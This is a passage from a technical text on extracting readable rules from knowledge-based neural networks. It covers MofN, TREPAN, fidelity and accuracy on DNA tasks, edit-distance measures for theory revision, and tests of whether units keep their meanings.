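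4. **Re-optimise the biases.** The earlier steps can change when a unit switches on, so the program freezes the weights and retrains the biases. It also makes the logistic function steeper, so that units behave more like yes-or-no rules. Unit Z doesn't need this step.
5. **Extract.** The program writes what remains as a weighted rule: Z if 6.1 × (number true among A, C and F) > 10.9.
6. **Simplify.** One true condition gives 6.1, which is too little, and two give 12.2. The final rule is "Z if at least 2 of A, C and F".

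When more than one group survives step 3, the last step may produce several rules. Suppose a unit switches on when 5.1 × (number true among B, C, D and E) + 3.5 × (number true among X, Y and Z) is more than 10. The unit switches on if at least two from the first group are true, at least one from the first and two from the second, or all three from the second, so MofN writes three rules. If it would need more than five rules, it leaves the rule in weighted form, which is exact but harder to compare with anything an advisor wrote.

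MofN's running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of links, while that of subset search grows exponentially. But MofN introduces some distortion, even for unit Z. When A and all four weak inputs are active, the sum of 10.5 is only just below the bias, and the original unit's activation is 0.40. After step 3 removes the weak links, the activation for the same inputs falls to 0.008. Both activations count as "off" under the extracted rule, but in the original network the next unit up receives 40 per cent of a full signal, which might be enough to change its output.

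MofN also needs weights that fall into clusters. Networks that start from rules usually have them, because compiling the rules sets most weights to about 4, −4 or 0, but ordinary networks often don't. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, adapted MofN to ordinary networks by adding a training penalty that pulls weights into clusters.

### Growing a tree from the network's answers

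Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* describes TREPAN, a program that examines a trained network only by querying it and produces a decision tree. The tree applies one test after another to a case until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer.

Programs that learn trees from labelled examples soon run short of data. Every question divides the examples between its branches, so the questions near the bottom are chosen using only a few. TREPAN can make up new cases and have the network label them. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, it used at least 1,000 cases to choose each question.

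The tree starts as a single leaf. At each stage TREPAN expands the leaf with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of cases that arrive at the leaf and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. A leaf that receives 40 per cent of cases and agrees on 90 per cent of them scores 0.04. One that receives only 10 per cent but agrees on half scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first. It looks for the single question that best separates the network's answers, then tries adding further conditions to turn it into an M-of-N question. It stops dividing a leaf once it is confident that the network gives the same answer to at least 95 per cent of the cases there. In these experiments it also stopped at 15 questions, to keep the tree readable.

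TREPAN makes up a case by choosing a value for each input at random, at the frequency found in the training data, while respecting the answers already given higher in the tree. Because it chooses the inputs separately, it can produce combinations that the training examples never contained. In the six soft-drink examples, popular-product and established-market always occur together, so one can't tell from the labels which of them matters. TREPAN would also try popular products without an established market and record the network's output. This helps check coverage beyond the training examples, but it may use some of the 15 questions on combinations that will never occur.

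Craven points out that TREPAN can also describe a network in only part of its input space. Someone checking the sabotage rule could fix popular-product and unsafe-packaging as true, vary everything else, and get a tree for just the cases the rule covers. TREPAN can also describe a single unit, which would recover a rule for product-liability in terms of the inputs.

### Accuracy and fidelity on the promoter task

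The standard test for these methods was promoter recognition, using 106 DNA sequences, each 57 letters long. Half are known promoters from the bacterium *E. coli*. The other half come from a piece of DNA that biologists believe has no promoters, because the relevant protein does not bind to it. The network has 228 inputs, with four for each position, one per possible letter. The original rules classify every sequence as a non-promoter, so they score 50 per cent.

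Training improved on this a great deal. Shavlik reports results from testing on each of the 106 sequences in turn, after training on the other 105. The network that started from the rules made 4 errors, an ordinary network made 8, and a program that learned a decision tree from the sequences made 19.

Towell and Shavlik found no significant difference in accuracy between the promoter networks and MofN's rules on sequences kept out of training. The MofN rules were significantly more accurate than those from subset search, and than those from a program that edits the original rules directly. A second task was to find splice junctions, the places where a cell cuts surplus material out of a gene's message. It has three possible answers, because there are two kinds of junction. Towell and Shavlik measured fidelity for both tasks on the examples used in training:

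| Task and method | Overall agreement with the network | Agreement where the network is right | Agreement where the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters, subset search | 87% | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| Promoters, MofN | 99% | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Splice junctions, subset search | 86% | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Splice junctions, MofN | 93% | 0.95 | 0.31 |

MofN's rules agree with the promoter network on 99 per cent of training examples. (This figure should lie between the two beside it but doesn't, perhaps because of averaging or rounding, so small differences in that row mean little.) But when the network is wrong, the rules agree with it only one time in ten. The promoter task has two answers, so the rules must be right the other nine times. The one-in-ten figure rests on few cases, since a trained network gets most of its training examples right, but agreement falls sharply in every row when the network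 is wrong.

One reason is that two systems can agree without either describing the other. Two competent doctors will give most patients the same diagnosis, but that doesn't show that one is copying the other. Shared mistakes are better evidence, and the MofN rules repeat few of the promoter network's mistakes.

The gap is smaller on new cases, at least in Craven's later experiments. He used ordinary networks and a larger set of promoter data, and applied both his version of MofN and TREPAN to the same networks:

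| Promoter results on test sequences | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 92.1% | – |
| MofN, Craven's version | 88.9% | 89.3% |
| TREPAN | 89.1% | 91.7% |

The error and disagreement rates show how often the MofN rules reproduce the networks' errors. The networks are wrong on 7.9 per cent of sequences and the rules on 11.1 per cent, and they disagree on 10.7 per cent. With two possible answers, exactly one side is wrong whenever they disagree. Adding the two error rates and subtracting the disagreement rate leaves 8.3 per cent, which counts every shared error twice. Both are therefore wrong on about 4.2 per cent of sequences, so the rules reproduce roughly half of the networks' errors. Where the networks are right, the rules agree 92 per cent of the time. TREPAN, which queries the network, does better by the same calculation, but it still agrees much less often on the networks'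 errors (about 66 per cent) than elsewhere (94 per cent).

TREPAN's fidelity also varies between tasks, so its fidelity to one network doesn't reliably predict its fidelity to another. In Craven and Shavlik's earlier experiments it was 85.7 per cent on promoters, 92.4 per cent on finding the parts of DNA that code for proteins, 94.1 per cent on diagnosing heart disease and 95.9 per cent on predicting a politician's party from votes in Congress.

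### Drift or extraction error

When extracted rules differ from the advisor's originals, training may have changed the network, or extraction may have misdescribed it. Comparing the two sets of rules can't separate these causes, but fidelity limits how far off the comparison can be. Suppose the original and extracted rules differ on a share g of cases, and the extracted rules and the network differ on a share e, which is 1 minus the fidelity. The original rules and the network must then differ on a share between g − e and g + e. If g is 12 per cent and fidelity is 99 per cent, they differ on between 11 and 13 per cent of cases. If fidelity is 89.3 per cent, the range is about 1 to 23 per cent.

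These limits hold only if all the figures come from the same cases. Fidelity on training examples is weak evidence of how well a rule for rare situations matches the network, and fidelity measured over all cases can be high even when the match is poor on the few that the rule covers.

Extraction can delete a rule that training left alone. Suppose the investor's rules go into a network and example 1, the only popular product in unsafe packaging, is missing from the training data. The product-liability unit could keep its weights of about 4 and still switch on for such a product. But it would stay off for all five remaining examples, so switching off its links would make no difference, and MofN's second elimination test would drop them. The sabotage rule would then be missing from the extracted set, and someone comparing that set with the investor's rules would wrongly blame training.

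To guard against this mistake, someone can run disputed cases through the network itself. If a condition is missing from the extracted rules, they can construct cases that differ only in that condition and see whether the network's answer changes. Comparing coverage doesn't require extraction, because the original rules and the network can be run on the same cases. Extraction is still needed to compare wording and to find changes that nobody thought to test.

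It also helps to extract rules from the network after compilation but before training, because any difference from the original rules at that point is extraction error. This control can't catch every such error, since compiled weights are tidier than trained ones and so easier to group.

### When the extracted rules beat the network

On the splice-junction task, MofN's rules scored slightly better on new examples than the network they were extracted from, even though the rules are a simplified copy of it. Towell and Shavlik attribute this to extraction removing the weak links that picked up accidental patterns during training. These links help on the training examples but make the network less accurate on new ones.

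There is good evidence that extracting rules from a trained network can leave out chance patterns the network memorised. Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991), in *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, found that extracted splice-junction rules did worse than the network on training examples but slightly better on test examples, which is consistent with this explanation. In early promoter tests, the rules also beat the network. When Towell and Shavlik changed the training method to reduce memorisation, the network improved while the rules stayed about as accurate, and the rules' advantage disappeared.

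The MONKS problems show the effect most clearly. In all but one of the conditions that Towell and Shavlik plotted, MofN's rules classified all 432 figures correctly after fewer training examples than the network needed. With training sets between those two sizes, someone who read only the rules would have concluded that the network had fully recovered the correct advice, when it still misclassified some figures.

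So pruning improves the rules but also makes them a worse record of the network. If people are going to use the network, an audit has to include the weak links, because they are part of it. The extracted rules could instead replace the network. Their fidelity would then hardly matter, because the rules would make the decisions and the advisor could judge them directly. This was realistic for promoters, where the rules were about as accurate as the network. In Craven's experiments, it would have lowered accuracy by about three percentage points.

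Repeating the training and extraction shows which details of an extracted rule to take seriously. Towell, Craven and Shavlik trained splice-junction networks on ten overlapping sets of examples and extracted rules each time. They examined units added without any advice, where accidental patterns are most likely. In a typical set of rules for these units, 14 of the 20 conditions also appeared in at least six of the other nine runs. The remaining six were less stable, and it would be unwise to treat conditions like these as well-founded revisions of anyone's advice.

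### What has changed since

Later methods work on larger networks and on other kinds of network. *Bern2Edge* lists DeepRED, which extracts rules from deep networks one layer at a time, and ECLAIRE, which makes such extraction practical at larger scale. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes NeSyFOLD, which works on networks that classify images. It records which filters are on for each image, then learns rules from that record, such as "bedroom if there is a bed and a pillow but no sink". The method often makes the rules more than 60 per cent smaller without reducing fidelity. Like MofN, it reduces graded activations to on or off, so a partly active filter has to count as one or the other.

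Recent work also treats fidelity more carefully than a single percentage allows. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests whether simple rules describe large networks trained to make predictions from tables of data. To pass, a rule's predicted probabilities must correlate with the network's at 0.85 or more, and its accuracy must be within three percentage points of the network's. A further test uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

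κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If a network answers "yes" to 5 per cent of cases, a rule that always answers "no" agrees with it 95 per cent of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0. The study requires a kappa of at least 0.8. It also rejects rules that stop matching the network when someone perturbs the network, to check that the rule reflects how the network reaches its answers.

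*ReasonX* (2026), a tool for asking questions about a model's decisions, estimates fidelity separately for each leaf of a tree. This is closer to what is needed to check advice, because a tree with high overall fidelity may still have one unreliable leaf, and the investor's sabotage rule may apply at that leaf.

High fidelity doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Faithful to What?* (2025) fitted a simple linear model to a network that predicts medical insurance costs. The linear model scored 0.92 for how closely it matched the network, yet it underperformed on the actual costs. Rules extracted with MofN, by contrast, could be more accurate than the network, so fidelity and accuracy need to be reported separately.

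Other researchers have tried to make the match exact, or at least as good as possible. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains that a network's answers can serve as labels for programs that find the best possible decision tree for a set of labels. The resulting tree makes the best available trade-off between fidelity and simplicity on those cases, though it may not match the network on other cases. The survey also describes a 2020 method that converts any model made of many decision trees into a single tree with identical behaviour. This eliminates extraction error for such models, but a person may not be able to read the resulting tree.

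*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) instead changes the network so that, under certain conditions, one can read its weights exactly as a logical formula. Where the conditions fail, the method approximates the formula and measures the error. The paper argues that extracting rules after ordinary training leaves an "irreducible fidelity gap". This is fair in practice but too strong in principle, since an unlimited subset search would reproduce a network whose units were all fully on or off, though nobody can run that search on a sizable network. The exact reading also doesn't help with networks already trained in the usual way.

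Even checking one extracted rule can be hard. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proved that deciding whether a rule holds for every input is co-NP-complete, for M-of-N rules as well as simpler ones. A single counterexample refutes a rule and is easy to verify, but no known method can always establish quickly that none exists. The proof covers networks with step-function units or ReLU units, the latter being common in modern networks. Wurm writes that, to his knowledge, nobody had attempted such verification before, but Craven and Shavlik had already credited Thrun with a way to verify M-of-N rules in 1995.

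The result concerns the worst case, so particular rules may be easy to check. For the soft-drink network, a program could try all 128 combinations of inputs. Promoter sequences of 57 letters have about 2 × 10³⁴ possible forms, and the 99 per cent fidelity of MofN's rules was measured on at most 106 of them.

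## Measuring how far the rules have moved

Once the refined rules are back in readable form, a person can compare them with the advisor's originals and count the differences. There are usually several ways to turn one text into the other, so the count needs a definition. Wogulis and Pazzani (1993), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Theory Revision Systems*, defined the distance between two sets of rules as the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other, where each edit adds, deletes or replaces one condition. They wanted to test the claim that a revision program makes only small changes to the theory it starts from, which nobody had measured.

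### Counting edits

*An Approach to Repairing and Evaluating First-Order Theories Containing Multiple Concepts* (Wogulis, 1994) gives the full definition. Rules are compared only if they have the same conclusion. For each conclusion, every rule, old or new, must be matched with at least one rule from the other set or with nothing. The matches are chosen to require the fewest edits in total, ignoring the order of the conditions. The distance is the sum of these totals over all conclusions.

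Wogulis's own example has two old rules and two new ones, all with the conclusion p:

- A1: p if t, a, m and e
- A2: p if x
- B1: p if t, i, m and e
- B2: p if t, o, m and e

| | B1 | B2 | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| A2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Nothing | 5 | 5 | – |

Turning A1 into B1 takes one edit, replacing a with i. Turning A2 into B1 takes four, one to replace x and three to add the other conditions. Deleting a rule takes one edit for each condition and one for the conclusion, so deleting A2 takes two. Matching the rules in order, A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, would take 1 + 4 = 5 edits. Making both new rules from A1 and deleting A2 takes only 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, so the distance is 4.

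Several new rules can come from the same old rule, so an exact copy adds nothing to the distance. This suits refinement, which may split a rule into two versions, but it also makes some quite foreign additions look like small changes. One possible repair to the soft-drink theory was a new rule to buy if the packaging is unsafe and the market is new. Written from nothing, the rule would add 3 to the distance. The closest match instead treats it as a copy of the buy-stock rule with both conditions replaced, which adds 2. Dropping superior-flavor, a far more sensible repair, adds 1.

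Wogulis gives several reasons to prefer revisions at a small distance from the original rules. An expert who understood the original rules can probably understand a minor variant of them. Small revisions also tend to preserve the intermediate concepts, which improve explanations. For example, the explanation for why John owes no loan payment can be that he is a full-time student and so qualifies for a deferment, whereas without those concepts it can only be that he is enrolled for 15 units and that 15 is at least 12.

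Accuracy can't show this difference. In another of Wogulis's examples, the original rule is that an uncle is any sibling of one of the child's parents. One program adds that the uncle must be male, and writes a second rule for men married to a parent's sibling. Another writes four rules, which treat nieces and nephews separately. Both results are correct in every case, but by the definition above, the first is 4 edits from the original and the second is 12.

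### More accurate, but no closer to the right rules

To test revision programs, Wogulis corrupted a correct theory and had a program revise the corrupted version using labelled examples. He then measured how far the revised theory was from both the corrupted theory and the correct one. The corrupted theory is like the advice as given, and the correct theory is like what the advisor would have written without mistakes.

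One task was to recognise illegal chess positions with only two kings and a rook on the board. Each corrupted theory had one extra rule, one missing rule, one extra condition and one missing condition. Wogulis compared his own program, A3, with an earlier one called FORTE:

| Program and number of examples | Accuracy | Distance from corrupted theory | Distance from correct theory |
|---|---|---|---|
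| A3, 50 | 95.09% | 2.75 | 5.90 |
| FORTE, 50 | 96.06% | 3.10 | 5.50 |
| A3, 250 | 98.89% | 3.83 | 6.22 |
| FORTE, 250 | 99.85% | 4.33 | 6.50 |

FORTE was about one percentage point more accurate, and A3 stayed 11 or 12 per cent closer to the theory it was given. That is hardly surprising, since A3 uses distance to choose between equally accurate revisions. The last column is more interesting. With 250 examples both programs were nearly perfect, yet their rules were no closer to the correct ones than with 50. (They were slightly further away, but the averages come from 20 trials in one case and 18 in the other, so the increase may mean nothing.)

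The result was starker for a theory of how people assign blame for harm. Wogulis made one to eight random changes to the theory, which lowered its accuracy to about 88 per cent with one change and 72 per cent with eight. After 100 examples, A3 had raised accuracy above 96 per cent at every level of corruption, but the revised theories were further from the correct theory than the corrupted ones were.

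Wogulis's explanation is that a great many theories are accurate, and the examples give no reason to prefer the one a person would have written. For example, the correct version of a theory about student loans counts a student as continuously enrolled only if the student is part-time and has never left school. The corrupted version omits the second condition, and A3 usually put it back in the wrong place, in the definition of a part-time student. Like the correct repair, this one takes one edit and gives the same answers about loans, but no expert would accept that someone who once dropped out can't be a part-time student now.

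The corrupted loan theory started 4 edits from the correct one. After 45 examples, A3's theories were nearly 100 per cent accurate, but they were about 4.5 edits from the corrupted theory and still 4.2 from the correct one. When Wogulis also supplied labels for eight intermediate concepts with each example, the distance from the correct theory fell towards zero, although A3 made about as many edits as before. So A3 had been making its edits in the wrong places, and labels on single terms, which the next section covers, can help with that.

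An auditor seldom has a correct theory to compare the rules against, so they can usually measure only the distance from the original advice. Based on Wogulis's evidence, a small distance means that little of the text changed, which is good, but it is weak evidence that the right text changed.

### Close in wording, far apart in meaning

Edit distance compares texts, so it can be badly wrong about meaning. Wogulis illustrates this with three definitions of a positive even number:

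1. The number is greater than zero and even.
2. Dividing the number by two leaves a remainder equal to zero, and this remainder is not greater than the number.
3. The number is less than zero and even.

Definitions 1 and 2 are meant to be equivalent, but they share no conditions, so the distance between them is 3. Definitions 1 and 3 are one edit apart, yet no number satisfies both. Ranking the rewrites of definition 1 by distance would therefore favor definition 3, which misclassifies every positive even number.

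Definition 2 also makes a small mistake. It counts zero as a positive even number because zero leaves a remainder of zero, which is not greater than zero. Definition 1 excludes zero. The mistake is easy to miss when reading the rules, but testing zero makes it obvious.

Later work changed the definition of distance to deal with rewording. *Theory Revision with Queries* uses the fewest edits that produce any theory equivalent to the target. Apart from the slip about zero, definitions 1 and 2 would then be at distance 0. This measure is useful for someone who cares only about answers, but it can hide a change that matters to an advisor. For example, the correct loan theory and A3's version give the same answers about loans. If equivalence means the same final answers, misplacing the condition about never leaving school counts as no change, whereas it counts as two edits under Wogulis's definition.

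The measured distance also depends on the notation used for the rules. In the promoter networks, one rule originally required six particular DNA letters, and after training a rule for the same site required any three of five of those letters. Written as an M-of-N rule, the new version drops one letter and lowers the threshold, which could reasonably count as two changes. Wogulis's definition covers only ordinary if-then rules, and "any three of five" takes ten such rules to express. Each of the ten deletes three of the original conditions, so the distance is 30. Both figures are valid, so an auditor has to write all the rules in the same notation before comparing distances.

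Edit distance also ignores which condition replaces which. In an example from the slides *A lexical bias for theory revision*, a program that judges changes by accuracy alone can produce a rule that grants a military deferment to anyone who is unemployed. Replacing "enlisted" with "unemployed" is one edit, the same as replacing it with "reservist". Brunk and Pazzani (1995), in *A Lexical Based Semantic Bias for Theory Revision*, addressed this by looking up a rule's terms in a hierarchy of word meanings and preferring rules whose terms are close together. This should catch the military example but would help less with the investor's product-liability rule, because no dictionary links popularity and packaging through sabotage.

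### Counting changed answers

The alternative is to ignore the text, run both sets of rules on the same cases, and count how often the answers differ:

coverage disagreement = number of cases where old and new rules give different answers / number of cases tried

This measure puts the even-number definitions in a more sensible order. On the numbers from 1 to 100, definitions 1 and 2 never differ, and definitions 1 and 3 differ on 50 per cent. Notation doesn't affect the measure either. Of the 4,096 possible six-letter sequences, the six-letter promoter rule holds for one and the looser rule holds for 424, so the two differ on about 10 per cent.

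But the result depends on the test cases. All three definitions of a positive even number agree on odd numbers, because all three exclude them. The error in definition 2 shows up only if the test set includes zero. The 10 per cent figure for promoters assumes that all sequences are equally likely, which isn't true of real DNA.

Labelled training examples are the most convenient test cases, but they are among the worst. Suppose the answers are yes or no and the revised rules get every training example right. The old and new rules then disagree on exactly the examples the old rules got wrong, so every revision that fits the examples, sensible or not, has the same rate of disagreement, which equals the old rules' error rate on the training examples.

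### Two revisions that fit the same examples

In the soft-drink theory, for example, it isn't hard to construct a rival to the revision that Koppel and colleagues obtained with PTR. Both revisions below delete superior-flavor from the rule about new markets.

- **PTR's revision** also adds celebrity-endorsement to the rule about popular products in established markets.
- **The rival revision** leaves that rule alone. Instead, it replaces unsafe-packaging in the product-liability rule with "no celebrity-endorsement", so that a popular product brings lawsuits unless a celebrity endorses it.

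Both revisions make two edits and get all six examples right, so accuracy and edit distance don't distinguish them. Coverage disagreement on the training examples doesn't either, because both revisions differ from the original theory on the four examples it got wrong.

Their answers do differ in other cases, such as a popular, celebrity-endorsed product in an established market, with unsafe packaging. Under both the original theory and PTR's revision, the answer is "don't buy", because the product is an easy target for sabotage. Under the rival revision, the answer is "buy", because the endorsement rules out lawsuits.

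Six inputs appear in at least one of the three theories, which allows 64 combinations, few enough to check them all:

| Cases tried | PTR's revision disagrees with the original | Rival revision disagrees with the original |
|---|---|---|
| The six training examples | 4 of 6 (67%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| All combinations | 12 of 64 (19%) | 20 of 64 (31%) |
| Product not popular | 8 of 32 (25%) | 8 of 32 (25%) |
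| Popular product, safe packaging | 4 of 16 (25%) | 6 of 16 (38%) |
| Popular product, unsafe packaging | 0 of 16 (0%) | 6 of 16 (38%) |

PTR's revision changes two-thirds of the investor's answers or none of them, depending on the cases. The last row is the relevant one for the worry about sabotage, because it contains exactly the cases that the product-liability rule was written to decide. PTR's revision changes none of those answers, while the rival changes the answer whenever the product also has a celebrity endorsement and its market is either established or new.

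The product-liability rule applies in 16 of the 64 combinations under the original theory and in 16 under the rival revision, but only eight combinations are common to both. Counting how often the rule applies would miss this difference, so an auditor has to compare the answers case by case.

Giving every combination equal weight is also a choice, and a strange one here, because it assumes that half of all soft drinks come in unsafe packaging. If instead one in a hundred does, and each of the other conditions still holds half the time, independently of the rest, PTR's revision disagrees with the original on 25 per cent of products, up from 19, because the cases where it always agrees have become rare. The rival's figure stays at 31 per cent, so the two revisions look more alike even though neither has changed.

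Realistic frequencies are right for estimating how many decisions will change once the system is in use, but they are a poor way to detect the loss of a rule about rare dangers. At these frequencies, only about 0.2 per cent of all cases are popular products in unsafe packaging for which the rival changes the answer. An auditor drawing products at random would need about 1,600 for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such product, but only seven if drawing solely from popular products in unsafe packaging.

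## Checking whether the terms still mean the same

The rule "Buy-stock if increased-demand and not product-liability" reads the same whether product-liability means lawsuits or anything that tends to go with a bad investment. Its edit distance is zero either way, and the final answers may match on every available example. To find this kind of drift, someone has to check which cases each term applies to.

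### The assumption of stable meanings

Extracted rules can use the advisor's names for units only if those units still mean roughly the same thing after training. In 1991, Towell and colleagues wrote that their observation of trained networks suggested this assumption was valid. Two years later, Towell and Shavlik wrote only that it usually held, and cited Sutton's doubt. Neither paper reports how many units were examined or what share kept their meaning, so the claim rests on the impressions of people who knew the networks well rather than on a measurement.

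Some of the stability was also built in. Towell and colleagues locked the incoming weights and biases of the units for "definitional" rules in their splice-junction network, so training could not change them.

Sutton's 1986 paper, *Two Problems With Backpropagation and Other Steepest-Descent Learning Procedures For Networks*, describes problems that may slow learning. One is that always taking the steepest way down works badly where the error surface has ravines, which curve much more sharply in some directions than in others. The backpropagation formula gives a more direct reason to worry that meanings may change, because a unit's error signal is proportional to the weight of its outgoing link. Training therefore makes its largest changes to units that already strongly influence the answer.

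For example, the product-liability unit has an outgoing weight of −4. Suppose the builder adds a spare unit with an outgoing weight of 0.01. If the product-liability unit's activation is 0.12 and the spare unit's is 0.5, the error signal is nearly 170 times as strong at the product-liability unit as at the spare one. Training therefore starts by changing the existing concept, even though the network has room for a new one.

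### When the network lacks a term

According to Towell and Shavlik, the meanings of terms can shift greatly when a network lacks a term it needs, because training modifies the existing terms to make up for it. Suppose examples 4 and 5 in the soft-drink data are "don't buy" because those drinks cost too much to make. The investor's rules have no term for thin profits, so training may use product-liability in its place.

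Towell and Shavlik wanted the system at least to flag rules whose terms had changed a lot in meaning, so that a person could review them. They thought it would be even better if KBANN could analyse the extracted rules, but left both ideas for future work.

In *Heuristically Expanding Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Opitz and Shavlik (1993) warn that when a theory is missing rules, training can corrupt the ones it has, including correct ones. Their *Connectionist Theory Refinement* describes a small theory with two rules for an intermediate concept b. The correct theory has a third: b if e and g and not d. Even after training on every possible example, the network compiled from the incomplete theory could not completely learn when the final answer was true, because it had no unit for the third rule and backpropagation doesn't create units.

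The splice-junction theory had the same gap in practice: it lacked some intermediate terms that the task needs. The theory came from biology textbooks and classified 61 per cent of the examples correctly. Towell and colleagues added units that each read 20 consecutive DNA letters, with neighbouring stretches overlapping by half. Each added unit fed only one output, so that different outputs could not use it to encode different features. The additions reduced the errors of both the network and the rules extracted from it.

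The new terms came from units added to the network, not from an advisor. These units started with weights near zero, so they had no meaning until training, and even then they had no names. Towell and colleagues labelled each one by the region of DNA it read until someone could work out its biological significance. One unit produced a rule that checks for the letters C, A and G just before the junction. The direction of a unit's signal was also arbitrary, since training could make it switch on when a feature was absent as easily as when it was present. To avoid rules full of double negatives, the researchers reversed any added unit with a negative bias before interpreting it.

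### How TopGen adds units

TopGen, Opitz and Shavlik's extension of KBANN, adds units during refinement. It trains the compiled network, finds the units that seem responsible for its mistakes, and tries adding a new unit at each of several places. It trains the enlarged networks, keeps the best one, and repeats.

To locate the mistakes, TopGen keeps two counters for every unit. *Analysis of Aging-Wearing for Military Vehicles by Using Machine Learning Algorithms* (2003), a report from Middle East Technical University, summarises how they work. TopGen treats each unit as either on or off. For each misclassified example, it checks whether reversing that unit alone would correct the final answer. One counter records how often the unit should have been on, and the other records how often it should have been off.

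As an illustration, this is the count for the soft-drink network before training, when it gets examples 2, 4, 5 and 6 wrong:

| Unit | Switching it on would correct | Switching it off would correct |
|---|---|---|
| Buy-stock | 2 and 6 | 4 and 5 |
| Increased-demand | 2 and 6 | 4 and 5 |
| Demand rule for popular products in established markets | 2 and 6 | 4 and 5 |
| Demand rule for new markets and superior flavor | 2 and 6 | none |
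| Product-liability | 4 and 5 | none |

All the nonzero counters equal two. TopGen breaks ties by preferring the units farthest from the output, which here are the two demand rules. It would therefore pass over the product-liability unit, but only because of that unit's position in the network. The labels on the final answer don't show which term is at fault or what the missing term is.

If a unit should have been on more often, TopGen adds another way to switch it on. If any one of the unit's inputs can switch it on, as with increased-demand, TopGen attaches a new unit as a further input. If the unit needs all its conditions, as with product-liability, TopGen creates an either-or unit above the old unit and a new one. If a unit should have been on less often, TopGen adds a new unit as an extra condition. The new unit has links from all the network's inputs, so training can make it respond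 to any of them.

Adding an alternative gives the old definition a better chance of surviving, because the old unit no longer has to cover the new cases. But it also makes it unclear which unit should carry the old name. If TopGen broadens product-liability, an either-or unit above the old one takes over the link to buy-stock. The old unit may still switch on for popular products in unsafe packaging, but the either-or unit also switches on for whatever the new unit has learned. If the name "product liability" moves to the either-or unit, its meaning becomes wider. If it stays on the old unit, the either-or unit needs another name, since it is the term that now affects the decision.

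According to the Middle East Technical University report, TopGen also relies on the assumption of stable meanings to determine how to add units, and it slows changes to the older weights.

Opitz and Shavlik compared TopGen with KBANN and with REGENT, a later program that also creates new networks by combining parts of successful ones. They used three DNA tasks: finding promoters, splice junctions, and the sites where a ribosome, the cell's protein-making machinery, attaches. TopGen and REGENT each considered 500 networks. The error rates below for KBANN and TopGen are approximate because they are calculated from REGENT's error rates and its reported percentage improvements.

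| Task | Internal units: KBANN | TopGen | REGENT | Test error: KBANN | TopGen | REGENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribosome-binding sites | 18 | 42.1 | 70.1 | 9.3% | 9.1% | 8.2% |
| Splice junctions | 21 | 28.4 | 32.4 | 5.3% | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| Promoters | 31 | 40.2 | 74.9 | 6.3% | 5.3% | 4.2% |

TopGen removed about 2, 6 and 15 per cent of KBANN's errors on the three tasks. It stopped improving after 10 to 30 networks, and Opitz and Shavlik attribute this mostly to the fact that it considers only networks that contain the whole original network. REGENT did better partly because it dropped that restriction and can delete units from the compiled network, including ones that stand for the advisor's terms.

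These results concern accuracy and size, so they don't show whether the advisor's terms kept their meaning better in the larger networks. The larger networks can also be harder to check. Opitz and Shavlik inspected some of REGENT's networks and found that large parts were either unused or duplicated other groups of units. In such a network, someone who tests only the unit labelled product-liability might miss several others that do the same job.

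Opitz and Shavlik also describe a stricter design by Fletcher and Obradovic, which adds new units beside the compiled network and leaves the original weights unchanged. This protects the advisor's definitions, but it also prevents training from removing a condition that the advisor got wrong.

### Testing a term against the advisor's labels

When someone tests a unit on cases that the advisor has labelled for the concept itself, the choice of cases matters more than their number. Useful cases are ones where the original meaning and a likely substitute give different answers. A popular product in unsafe packaging, for example, would not show whether product-liability had come to mean "popular product", because the unit should switch on under either meaning.

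The following table gives the activations of three hypothetical versions of the product-liability unit, all with a bias of 6. The first still has its compiled weights. The second has weights of 7 for popular-product and 3 for unsafe-packaging, so popular-product alone determines whether it switches on. The third has weights of 4 for popular-product, unsafe-packaging, superior-flavor and ecologically-correct, so any two of them switch it on.

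| Case | Investor's label | Compiled unit | Unit that tracks popularity | Unit that needs any two of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular, unsafe packaging | liability | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Popular, safe packaging | none | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Not popular, unsafe packaging | none | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Popular, safe packaging, superior flavor | none | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Not popular, unsafe packaging, superior flavor | none | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
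| Not popular, safe packaging, superior flavor, ecologically correct | none | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.88 |

The first case can't distinguish the three units. The first three cases, which vary only the two conditions in the investor's rule, reveal the unit that tracks popularity but not the one that responds to flavor. Detecting the flavor unit requires cases that also vary the other inputs. The errors suggest what each unit now means. The popularity unit is wrong on both popular products in safe packaging, and the flavor unit is wrong whenever flavor makes up for a missing condition.

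As with fidelity, a single agreement figure can look high when the concept is rare. It is better to report separately how often the unit switches on when the advisor says the concept is present and how often it switches on when the advisor says the concept is absent.

A dozen well-chosen cases can expose a particular substitute, but they can't show that errors are rare. If a unit matches the label on all 12 randomly chosen cases of some kind, its error rate on that kind could still be as high as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If it matches on all of 60 such cases, that limit falls to about 5 per cent.

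The labels should come from the advisor's judgment of each case, preferably made before the advisor has seen the unit's answer. Labels generated from the original rule are quicker to produce, but they test only whether the unit still follows the rule. The investor might judge that an obscure drink with a celebrity endorsement and unsafe packaging does risk a lawsuit, even though it doesn't under the written rule. If the unit has learned the same thing in training, its answer would be marked wrong against labels from the rule.

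A unit can also keep its meaning but stop affecting the answer. The original promoter theory required both contact with a protein and a suitable conformation, or twist, of the DNA. After training, the rules that Towell and Shavlik extracted disregarded conformation, whether they used MofN or subset search. A program that edits rules directly also dropped the conformation rules, so the cause was probably the data rather than the network. Even if the conformation unit still agreed with a biologist's labels, it would no longer have affected the answer.

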